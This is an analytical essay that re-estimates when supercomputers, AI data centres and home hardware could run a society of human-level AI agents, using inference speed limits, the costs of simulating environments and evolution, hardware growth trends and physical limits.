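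Cannell's minimum of 1,000 GPUs assumes that an AGI needs storage on the scale of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* disputes this, estimating that the brain's learned information is at most about 100 billion bits, or about 12 gigabytes. It concludes that one gaming GPU would probably be plenty for a human-level agent at human speed. If so, a hundred different minds would need about a hundred gaming GPUs, and Spigler's linear rule would hold from the first agent.

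### Buying speed instead of numbers

In practice, running agents faster is harder than running more of them, because some steps can't start until others have finished. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, calls the longest chain of such steps the critical path. Adding 1,024 numbers takes one processor about a thousand steps. With enough processors it takes ten rounds, since each round adds the numbers in pairs and halves how many are left. Extra processors hardly help in predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another, because each position depends on the one before. Under Amdahl's law, if 1 per cent of a job is strictly sequential, no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster.

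A language model's output is sequential in this sense, since each token depends on the earlier ones. Engineers can still divide the work within a token among many chips, but the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in each of the network's layers. Erdil models the time per token on G chips, each working at full efficiency, as:

time per token = L × r × h × 2(√G − 1) + p × P / (G × M)

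L is the number of layers, r is the number of times per layer that the chips combine results, and h is the delay for one hop between chips, about a microsecond. Adding chips shortens the reading time on the right but lengthens the delays on the left, so speed peaks at a certain number of chips, regardless of cost. For Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's H100, the formula gives a peak of 234 tokens a second with 26 chips, compared with 24 for one chip and about 160 for a hundred. Using 26 chips instead of one therefore makes a single agent about ten times as fast.

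Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, are more optimistic about the top speed. They assume that up to 128 chips can combine their results in 1.5 microseconds, a delay based on the fastest chips that engineers have demonstrated. Their model gives these results for Llama-405B on 128 chips:

| Use of the 128 chips | Copies running | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
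| One copy, 4,000 tokens in view | 1 | 776 | 776 |
| As many copies as fit, 4,000 tokens in view | about 12,000 | 28 | 337,000 |
| One copy, 128,000 tokens in view | 1 | 743 | 743 |
| As many copies as fit, 128,000 tokens in view | about 380 | 42 | 16,000 |

Running one agent 28 times as fast reduces the total work by a factor of more than 400 with 4,000 tokens in view, and by a factor of about 20 with 128,000. Spigler's formula includes no such loss.

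Some of these limits will loosen. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples the speed limit set by reading weights from memory, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and requires only a software change. Faster memory also helps. But Davies and colleagues think going beyond 10,000 tokens a second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

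The size of the network affects speed most. Erdil finds that top speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights. A network with 10^14 weights, one per synapse, would be about 1,400 times as large as Llama 3 70B and so about 38 times slower, at six tokens a second. This is a long extrapolation, but the result is close to human pace if human experience is divided, as Cannell does, into steps of about 200 milliseconds, or five a second. Cannell also expects brain-sized networks on GPUs to run at about the brain's own speed. If so, a million GPUs would support a million agents in real time, and Spigler's society could not run faster than real time on such chips.

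However, working systems are already much faster than that. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that Cerebras chips run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. Loosely counting each token as one of Cannell's steps, that is 150 times human pace. Cannell's limit is therefore a serious obstacle only if human-level agents need networks as large as the brain.

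Speed now also has a market price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* each offer a model at up to 2.5 times its usual output speed. Anthropic charged six times the standard rate per token for this in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, and twice the standard rate from May, according to claudefa.st's *fast mode*. Under Spigler's assumption there would be no premium, because a faster agent would need the machine for proportionately less time. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but doubling the computing requirement for a modest speed-up seems reasonable, and it delays the date by one doubling period.

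The speed of light limits extreme speed-ups. According to Sandberg, the parts of a computer must be close enough for a signal to cross between them within one cycle. Each step of processing in a brain takes about 10 milliseconds, and light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time. At a speed-up of 1,000 the distance shrinks to 3 kilometres, and at a million to 3 metres. Very fast minds therefore have to be small, which makes them hard to cool. Cannell calculates that brain-like hardware drawing 10 watts at the brain's speed would draw about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. Packed into the volume of a brain, the fastest version would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Spigler's own examples, with speed-ups of 10 or so, are far below these limits.

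Speed is still worth the computing power in some cases. A problem that needs ten years of consecutive thought takes ten years in real time, however many agents work on it, but one year at a speed-up of 10. For this reason, Spigler expects that adding agents will eventually stop helping. Hutter thinks a larger society can produce more inventions per year, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good it is. He also considers agents that speed up while their surroundings don't. They have longer to think about each observation but get fewer observations per year they experience, and there may be a limit to how much thinking can make up for that.

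### The cost of the world

The computation needed to simulate the agents' environment depends on their work. For mathematics or programming, the environment can consist of text, files and messages. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that AI programs often develop in environments as bare as symbolic mathematics or a simple game tournament. If each agent's environment used the equivalent of a 10^12 FLOP/s desktop computer, it would add one part in 10,000 to the 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain, so Spigler is right to ignore the extra computation for this kind of environment.

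Agents who design computers or machines need more computing. Spigler mentions COMSOL Multiphysics, a program engineers use to test designs in simulation. Such programs typically divide an object into small cells and calculate how heat, stress or electric fields change in each. Halving the width of the cells produces eight times as many, and if the program also has to halve its time steps, the work increases sixteenfold. The overhead can therefore be almost any size, depending on how much detail the engineers want. If the agents' simulations used nine times as much computing as their thinking, the total would be ten times Spigler's figure. With a two-year doubling time, that would delay the date by 6.6 years.

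The agents' own computers belong in this budget as well. At a speed-up of 100, a test that runs for an hour on an outside machine takes up 100 hours of the agents' time. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, describes how Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, used AI to help trace a fault in a graphics driver. He arrived at a one-line fix after 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts, and a model that wrote tokens faster would not have shortened the restarts. Amdahl's law also applies here, so if waiting takes up a tenth of a project at ordinary speed, faster thinking can never make the whole project more than ten times as fast. The operators can reduce the waiting by supplying faster machines, but a machine 100 times as fast may not exist.

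Simulating a world detailed enough to seem real to its inhabitants could take far more computation than simulating the inhabitants. The nearest available estimates are for simulating the surroundings in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected several in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Nuño Sempere's lowest estimate was 5 × 10^27 floating-point operations in total. Erdil arrived at 10^45 from the solar energy the Earth receives, and the blogger meanderingmoose gave 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules. Over a billion simulated years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, these totals range from about 10^11 to 3 × 10^43 operations per simulated second. The lowest is negligible next to the 10^18 FLOP/s for a society of agents, but the highest would delay the date by about 85 doublings, or 170 years at two years each.

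Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and gave up, partly because they could not tell how much more computation present-day simulations would need with so many more interacting parts. A simulation might not need to include molecules if its inhabitants never used a microscope, but Spigler's agents are scientists. He also points out that they would have to know a good deal about the outside world to do research that is useful there, and that this knowledge might lead them to discover that they are in a simulation. Telling them from the start takes much less computation, but the operators then have to contain agents who know where they are.

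### Re-running evolution

So far the calculation has assumed that somebody can already build a human-level agent. If nobody can, a last resort would be to simulate the evolution of nervous systems until human-level minds appeared. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. Their calculation has the same form as Spigler's, with neurons in place of agents and a speed-up of a billion, since they wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into one year:

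10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

10^24 × 10, to allow for all other animals = 10^25 neurons

10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 = total FLOP/s

They gave the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Only the upper end is consistent with their inputs. They assume that simulating a very simple neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s and that modeling neurons in groups can reduce this by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The minimum is then about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which makes the total 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published lower end.

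A later estimate supports the correction. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which Ahuja and Schmidt review, multiplies 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 animals at 10^4 FLOP/s each to get 10^41 operations. Performing them in one year would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom compared their range with Japan's K computer, then the world's fastest at 10^16 FLOP/s, and reckoned that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century of that growth is about 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring a machine like K to roughly 10^31. That only just reaches the published lower end. The corrected figures take longer:

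| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP/s | Years of growth from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 10^34 | 121 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 141 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1,200,000 | 10^40 | 161 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^10 | 10^44 | 188 |

These totals do not include simulating bodies or surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom judge that more hardware, specialised chips or a longer run would save only a few orders of magnitude. A better search could save more, because evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into things like immune systems and repeating mutations that had always been lethal. They could not say how much an engineer would save by avoiding this waste, but mention 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. Saving 5 would reduce the lowest total to 10^29 FLOP/s, far beyond any existing machine,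 while saving 25 would reduce it to 10^9, which an ordinary phone can manage.

The estimate could also be too low, because one planet's history may not be typical. Any civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced it, whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^1000. If the Earth was lucky, a single re-run would probably fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises Shulman and Bostrom's argument that the separate appearance of intelligent behaviour in octopuses, crows and elephants is evidence against the need for extreme luck, but this does not settle how much luck the last steps to human intelligence took. One of the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected makes an allowance for luck of up to six orders of magnitude, which would add another 40 years at the growth rate in the table.

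## Choosing the machine and its growth rate

The date formula takes a machine's present speed and its doubling time, and both have to describe the same machine. In 2018, when Spigler's paper appeared, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory topped the TOP500 list and was also the leading machine for AI, so there was little doubt about which computer was the world's most powerful. In 2026 there are two candidates. LineShine, a scientific supercomputer, leads the TOP500. But Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceXAI has filled with AI chips, can in theory do about 500 times as many operations per second, partly because AI chips use shorter numbers. The TOP500 record also grew more slowly, taking four years to double, while the record for AI data centres has doubled every seven to nine months.

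"Home workstation" is even vaguer. In 2026, desktop machines for running AI models cost from about $12,000 to $93,000, and most households don't own anything comparable.

### The fastest public supercomputer

LineShine's 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s is its measured speed on HPL, a test that times a machine solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The processors' theoretical peak is 2.736 × 10^18, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so LineShine reached about 80 per cent of it. Real programs usually do worse. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) compared each year's top HPL score with the speed of the program that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing on large machines. The winners averaged about half the top score. On HPCG, a test that depends much more on memory,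 LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16, or 1 per cent of its HPL score, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

The fastest computer on the first TOP500 list, in 1993, scored 59.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Frontier's score in May 2022 was 18 million times as high, which is 24 doublings in 29 years, or one every 14 months. A presentation from NLA Group (2021) shows the same rate since the late 1970s, when the fastest computer ran an earlier form of the TOP500 benchmark at 14 million FLOP/s.

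Growth slowed during the period that average covers. The top machine of 2013 scored 33.9 × 10^15, and the record then doubled about every 21 months, five times in all, to reach Frontier's score. LineShine arrived 49 months after Frontier and is almost exactly twice as fast. The record rises in jumps, so a growth rate taken from a single interval can mislead. If LineShine's owners had not entered it, El Capitan would still lead with 1.809 × 10^18, only 64 per cent above Frontier. Over the whole period from 2013 to 2026, the record doubled every 26 months.

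*Green HPC* (2024) gives a doubling time of 1.87 years for the TOP500 since it began, which is too slow to match the record scores. At that rate, the top score would have grown from its 1993 level to about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2022, one four-hundredth of what Frontier achieved. Forecasters who want a trend for the top machine should calculate it from the record scores.

Strohmaier and colleagues explain the early part of the slowdown. A supercomputer can improve because each processor is faster or because it has more of them. Until 2008, speeds across the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year. Nearly all of that growth is accounted for by two factors measured in a sample of conventional machines: the speed of each processor grew by a factor of 1.45 a year, and the number of processors by 1.29. After 2008, processors kept improving at the same rate, but their number grew by a factor of only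 1.07 a year. Growth at the bottom of the list fell to a factor of 1.55 a year, so 11 years brought a hundredfold improvement instead of a thousandfold one. Buyers had mostly stopped ordering bigger machines, though the technology itself had not slowed much at that point.

Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, suggested why. The highest-power machine on the list drew nearly 18 megawatts by 2017, and a computing centre that has reached the limit of its power supply must build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips. Owners were also keeping their machines longer, and the average system stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008.

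LineShine is about twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022, but it also uses about twice the electricity, roughly 42 megawatts instead of 21. It performs about 52.0 billion operations per second for each watt, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), while TOP500 listed 52.23 billion for Frontier in 2022. However, LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, and the United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, so its efficiency is a poor guide to what the best chips can do.

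The list is also becoming less complete. Only 27 of the 500 systems in November 2026 were new, the lowest number ever by a wide margin (TOP500, 2026). Until 2012, a typical edition had about 190 new systems. Entry is voluntary, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note that companies have little reason to take part, because running the test uses time they could spend on training AI or serving customers. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low turnover to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. The slow growth of the TOP500 record is therefore partly due to who enters the list.

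### The largest AI data centre

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings with AI chips and a common owner or operator. The buildings are usually within 10 kilometres of each other and are not necessarily networked together. Nobody runs HPL on these sites. Their speeds are theoretical, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum rate. Epoch AI converts these speeds into H100-equivalents. One H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second.

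Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked in the world's top ten at launch. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

Since then the record for a single site seems to have grown faster. Epoch AI lists 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024, 300,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in June 2025 and 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The fitted trend is 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. It is based on only ten records, most of which Epoch AI estimated from a site's power supply. When Epoch AI varied the estimates at random to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, a doubling every five to ten months.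 The older nine-month doubling time falls inside that range, so growth may not have accelerated.

Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.112 million on 15 June, based on company filings and on the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible from above. That is 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second at 8 bits, or about 1.1 × 10^21 at 16 bits, just above the top of Spigler's range. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) raised the figure to 1.5 million. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated a day later, still listed the site at 946 megawatts, as in June, so the increase may reflect a revised estimate rather than new chips.

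Colossus 2 is also a test of the nine-month trend. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from March 2025, and the machine they projected for June 2027 closely resembles the one SpaceXAI was running in June 2026.

| | Projected for June 2027 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 1 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| AI chips | 500,000 | about 440,000 |
| Power | 1 gigawatt | 0.95 gigawatts |
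| Cost | $25 billion, hardware only | $35.8 billion, all capital costs |

Pilz and colleagues estimate that a data centre's buildings cost about $10 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting that leaves about $26 billion for the hardware of Colossus 2, close to the projection. The chips were about as good and as expensive as the trend implied, but the machine came a year early because a company spent the money sooner.

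Growth will probably pause next, since Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. If Colossus 2 had 1.1 million in mid-2026, the largest site's capacity would double about every ten months on average.

The owner of such a site would not normally give all of it to one project. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, for example, share Colossus 2. A project that gets a quarter of the site is two doublings behind, which delays the date by only about a year and a half if each doubling takes nine months.

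A society of agents also doesn't have to fit in one place. The chips that run a single fast agent must be close together, but the agents can exchange messages over an ordinary long-distance link, so a company could spread them across all its sites. At the extreme, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together these could do 2 × 10^22 operations per second, about 18 times as many as Colossus 2, although no single project could obtain them all.

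The choice of machine changes which country is ahead. China has the fastest computer on the TOP500, but Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the American Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### A machine for the home

The best way to define a home machine is by its price, because a forecaster who follows the most powerful desktop on sale will count rising prices as technical progress.

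Nvidia's DGX Station is a desktop computer design built around its GB300 chip, and several companies sell versions of it. TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100* lists Supermicro's version at $92,887 before tax, compared with $12,299 for Apple's Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip and 256 gigabytes of memory. The DGX Station has 748 gigabytes of memory, but only 252 of them are the fast memory next to the AI processor, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available at Last*.

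NVIDIA advertises up to 20 × 10^15 operations per second for the workstation, but that is the speed for 4-bit numbers. At Colossus 2, 110,000 GB300 chips provide the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, so each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s. The workstation should therefore reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, an eighth of the advertised figure. ServeTheHome suspects that NVIDIA is using partly defective chips in the desktop version, with one of the eight memory stacks switched off, so the true speed may be slightly lower.

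At that price a dollar buys about 2.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The ratio will vary between products, but it gives a rough speed for smaller budgets:

| Budget | 16-bit FLOP/s in 2026 | Delay compared with $93,000, if speed per dollar doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| $93,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | none |
| $10,000 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 6.4 years |
| $1,000 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 13 years |

Moravec and Kurzweil assumed a machine price of $1,000. Spigler named no price, and a gap of 13 years is more than half his range of dates for home machines. A price of $10,000 is a reasonable compromise, since it is close to the price of the Mac Studio and an enthusiast might pay it.

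With a fixed budget, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, so performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3). Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then by about 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. Three years of data with one such jump are a weak basis for a forecast of several decades. The figures are also for data-centre chips, and they include Google's and Amazon's chips at the price those companies pay their manufacturers, which no household could get.

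Epoch AI's older, broader study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the most powerful graphics chips at the time. Two years is therefore a sensible doubling time for a home machine, with three years as a cautious alternative.

### Growth from better chips and growth from spending

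Pilz and colleagues found an equal split, with 1.6 times a year from more chips and 1.6 times from faster ones, but this overstates the role of technical progress because buyers pay more for faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose about 37 times. The 1.6 for faster chips also partly reflects buyers' choices, because the owners of the largest machines pick the newest chips. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman calculates that the 16-bit speed of AI chips in general grew 36 per cent a year.

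Splitting growth by cost or by power gives a better idea of how much of it came from spending. Pilz and colleagues also found that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew 1.9 times a year and their power needs 2.0 times. These are the three ways to split growth of about 2.5 times a year:

| Split by | Growth in size | Growth from better technology | Share of the doublings due to size |
|---|---|---|---|
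| Chips | 1.6 times as many | 1.6 times the speed of each | 50% |
| Cost | 1.9 times the money | 1.3 times the speed per dollar | 70% |
| Power | 2.0 times the power | 1.34 times the speed per watt | 70% |

More recent figures agree with the last row. Epoch AI found that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while the computing record grew 3.3-fold a year. Efficiency therefore grew 1.4-fold a year, and about 70 per cent of the doublings in computing again came from using more power.

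Individual machines show the same thing. Colossus 1 in March 2025 was 57 times as fast as Summit in 2019, but it cost about 35 times as much and drew 23 times the power. On those figures, speed per dollar rose by only 60 per cent in six years. That figure probably understates the improvement, because Summit was a government machine and governments often get large discounts.

Spending also explains why the two kinds of supercomputer diverged in speed. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus 1 cost about $7 billion. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of the leading company-owned AI machines grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for those owned by governments and universities.

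The distinction matters because better chips help everyone, including someone with $10,000 to spend, while a larger budget helps only its owner and cannot grow forever. If the largest AI site cost $35.8 billion in 2026 and that cost grew 1.9 times a year, one site would cost about $22 trillion by 2036, roughly two thirds of annual US economic output. If its power demand doubled every year, the site would need about 970 gigawatts, around twice the country's average electricity consumption. Spending growth must therefore slow well before then, so the nine-month doubling time cannot be extrapolated for decades.

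The date formula can allow for this with two doubling times:

Date = Y + T + D2 × log2(R / (C × 2^(T/D1)))

T is the number of years spending keeps growing, D1 is the doubling time during those years, and D2 is the doubling time afterwards, when only price-performance improves. If the machine reaches R within the first T years, the original formula with D1 is enough.

For example, a forecaster may need a machine 1,000 times as fast as today's. Growth of 2.5 times a year would produce it in 7.5 years. If spending levels off after four years, the machine will be 39 times as fast at that point, and the remaining factor of 26 will take another 9.4 years at a doubling every two years, for a total of 13.4 years. If spending levels off at once, the total is 20 years.

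### Physical limits

For several decades smaller transistors were also faster and cooler. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, in an argument that engineers call Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by the same factor. Its voltage can fall by that factor too, and it can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power halves. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the chip produces the same heat while doing 2.8 times as much work.

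This stopped in about 2005, when designers could no longer reduce the voltage with each generation because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With a constant voltage, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat. Designers responded by holding the frequency down and putting more processors, or cores, on each chip. Strohmaier and colleagues found that in the TOP500, the speed of a single core stagnated in the later 2000s while the number of cores per chip kept rising. LineShine has nearly 14 million cores, which run at only 1.55 gigahertz, slower than those of many home computers from twenty years ago.

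Since 2005, computing power has grown mostly by doing more things at once, which is more useful for adding agents to a simulated society than for speeding them up.

Energy per operation is now the main physical constraint. Frontier and LineShine each use about 19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 64-bit operation. Colossus 2, at full speed, uses about 0.9 picojoules for a 16-bit one. A machine with LineShine's efficiency would need 19 gigawatts to perform 10^21 operations per second, while Colossus 2 performs that many 16-bit operations with less than one gigawatt.

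Energy efficiency could still improve a lot in principle. Landauer's limit for erasing 16 bits is about 20 million times lower than the energy Colossus 2 uses per operation. The efficiency of leading AI machines has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, doubling every 2.4 years, and at that rate it would take nearly 60 years to reach the limit. Practical obstacles could appear much sooner, as the end of Dennard scaling did when transistors were still far above Landauer's limit.

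Power may limit home machines before money does. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of Nvidia's workstation takes about 2 kilowatts, which is near the most an ordinary household socket can supply. Once a machine draws that much, its speed can grow only as fast as chips become more efficient. A doubling time of 2.4 years would then be more appropriate than two, at least for homes without special wiring.

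### Whether the spending can continue

Pilz and colleagues expected power supply to be the main obstacle for the largest machines. If their trend continues, the largest machine in June 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s with two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought that making the chips and raising the money were feasible. Manufacturers might produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so one machine would take between 1 and 27 per cent of that year's output. But 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses.

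The largest sites already have power demands comparable to those of cities. New Carlisle had reached 1,037 megawatts by November 2026, and the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi instead of waiting for the electricity grid to catch up. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 of them in satellite images from May 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had joined a lawsuit alleging that the turbines lacked permits, and it asked a court to shut them down. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A company can therefore avoid waiting for the grid, but a court could then cut off its power supply. Spreading the agents over several sites would also reduce the power needed at each.

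Growth over the next two years looks fairly secure. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so most of the sites that could hold the record in early 2028 already appear in satellite images or planning documents. Chip supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It also puts growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. According to an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

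There are signs of strain, however. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing it. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4 per cent of US GDP by early 2026. It could double again, and perhaps twice more, but each doubling would require as much extra money as all the earlier ones combined.

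Supporters of continued growth can answer that AI differs from scientific computing, which depended on government budgets and produced little revenue. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment leads to better AI, which attracts users, whose payments attract more investment. The disagreement is about how long revenue can keep up with spending. If AI systems start doing a large part of the economy's work, spending could reach levels that no earlier technology justified. If revenue disappoints, growth could stop within a couple of years, because companies can cancel chip orders much faster than they can build power stations.

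When buyers of TOP500 supercomputers stopped enlarging their machines in about 2008, performance growth slowed to roughly the rate at which processors were improving. Growth in AI data centres would probably slow in the same way once their operators stop enlarging them. The evidence supports a doubling time of nine months until about 2030 and two years after that, though the calculation is worth repeating with the change in 2028.

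These are reasonable inputs for the date formula, with a slower alternative for each machine:

| Machine | Speed in 2026 (FLOP/s) | Doubling time | Slower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest public supercomputer | 2.2 × 10^18, measured, 64-bit | 2.2 years | 4 years |
| Largest AI data centre | 1.1 × 10^21, theoretical, 16-bit | 9 months until 2030, then 2 years | 10 months until 2028, then 3 years |
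| $10,000 of home hardware | 2.7 × 10^14, theoretical, 16-bit | 2 years | 3 years |

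## Computing the date and its margin of error

### Reconstructing Spigler's dates

Spigler gives a window of 2020 to 2040 for the top supercomputer and 2055 to 2075 for a home workstation, without showing how he calculated them. The 20-year width of each window implies that he assumed a doubling about every two years.

Running that rate backwards gives the speeds he started from. The paper appeared in 2018, one doubling before 2020 and 18.5 doublings before 2055:

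10^18 ÷ 2^1 = 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the supercomputer

10^18 ÷ 2^18.5 = 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the workstation

The supercomputer figure is too high. Summit took first place in June 2018 with an HPL score of 1.223 × 10^17, according to TOP500 (2018). An upgrade raised the score to 1.434 × 10^17 by November, according to HPCwire's *US Leads Supercomputing with #1, #2 Systems & Petascale Arm* (2018). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New DOE System Named No. 1 on Latest TOP500 List* gives Summit's theoretical peak as 2 × 10^17, which is still less than half of what Spigler's dates require. If performance doubled every two years from the June score, it would reach 10^18 in 2024 and 10^21 in 2044. On his own assumptions, Spigler's supercomputer dates are therefore about four years too early.

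Spigler may have rounded his dates to 2020 and 2040. If speed doubled every 18 months, Summit's successors would reach the two thresholds in 2023 and 2038. But that rate doesn't fit his workstation dates of 2055 and 2075, because the first would imply a starting speed ten times as high as the second. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes 10^16 FLOP/s as comparable to present-day supercomputers. Starting from that speed and doubling every two years would give 2031 and 2051.

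The workstation figure is more realistic. According to TOP500's *June 2018* (2018), Summit had 4,356 nodes with six Nvidia V100 graphics chips in each, or 26,136 chips in all. Dividing Summit's score by the number of chips gives about 4.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. A workstation with one V100 would have been 1.7 times as fast as Spigler's figure, which moves his dates by only a year and a half.

Both comparisons use 64-bit arithmetic. At the lower precision that neural networks can use, a V100 reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s, and starting from that speed would make the workstation dates ten years earlier, 2045 and 2065. Summit's chips could together do about 2.6 × 10^18 lower-precision operations per second, so at this precision Summit was already above the bottom of Spigler's range in the year he published.

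Spigler also set a fixed gap of 35 years between the two machines. At two years per doubling, this makes the supercomputer 185,000 times as fast as the workstation, and the ratio never changes because both improve at the same rate. In practice, the largest machines have also grown by adding chips, which a household can't do. Colossus 2 is about four million times as fast as $10,000 of home hardware, a gap of 44 years at Spigler's rate.

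### Recalculating from 2026

LineShine's score of 2.198 × 10^18 is a factor of 455, or 8.8 doublings, below 10^21. The table counts from mid-2026 and rounds to the nearest year.

| Machine | Doubling time | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spigler's supercomputer | 2 years | 2020 | 2040 |
| Fastest public supercomputer, 64-bit | 14 months (average for 1993 to 2022) | reached in 2022 | 2037 |
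| | 2 years | reached in 2022 | 2044 |
| | 2.2 years (average since 2013) | reached in 2022 | 2046 |
| | 4 years (Frontier to LineShine) | reached in 2022 | 2062 |
| Largest AI data centre, 16-bit | not needed | reached by 2018 | reached in 2026 |
| Spigler's workstation | 2 years | 2055 | 2075 |
| $10,000 of home hardware, 16-bit | 2 years | 2050 | 2070 |
| | 2.2 years | 2053 | 2075 |
| | 3 years | 2062 | 2092 |

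The most defensible date for the public supercomputer is the mid-2040s. Performance stopped doubling every 14 months more than a decade ago, and the four-year doubling time comes from a single interval between two machines. From Summit in 2018 to LineShine in 2026, the record grew 18-fold, or a doubling every 1.9 years. Because this is close to the assumed two years per doubling, the calculation from 2026 gives 2044, the same year as the corrected calculation from 2018.

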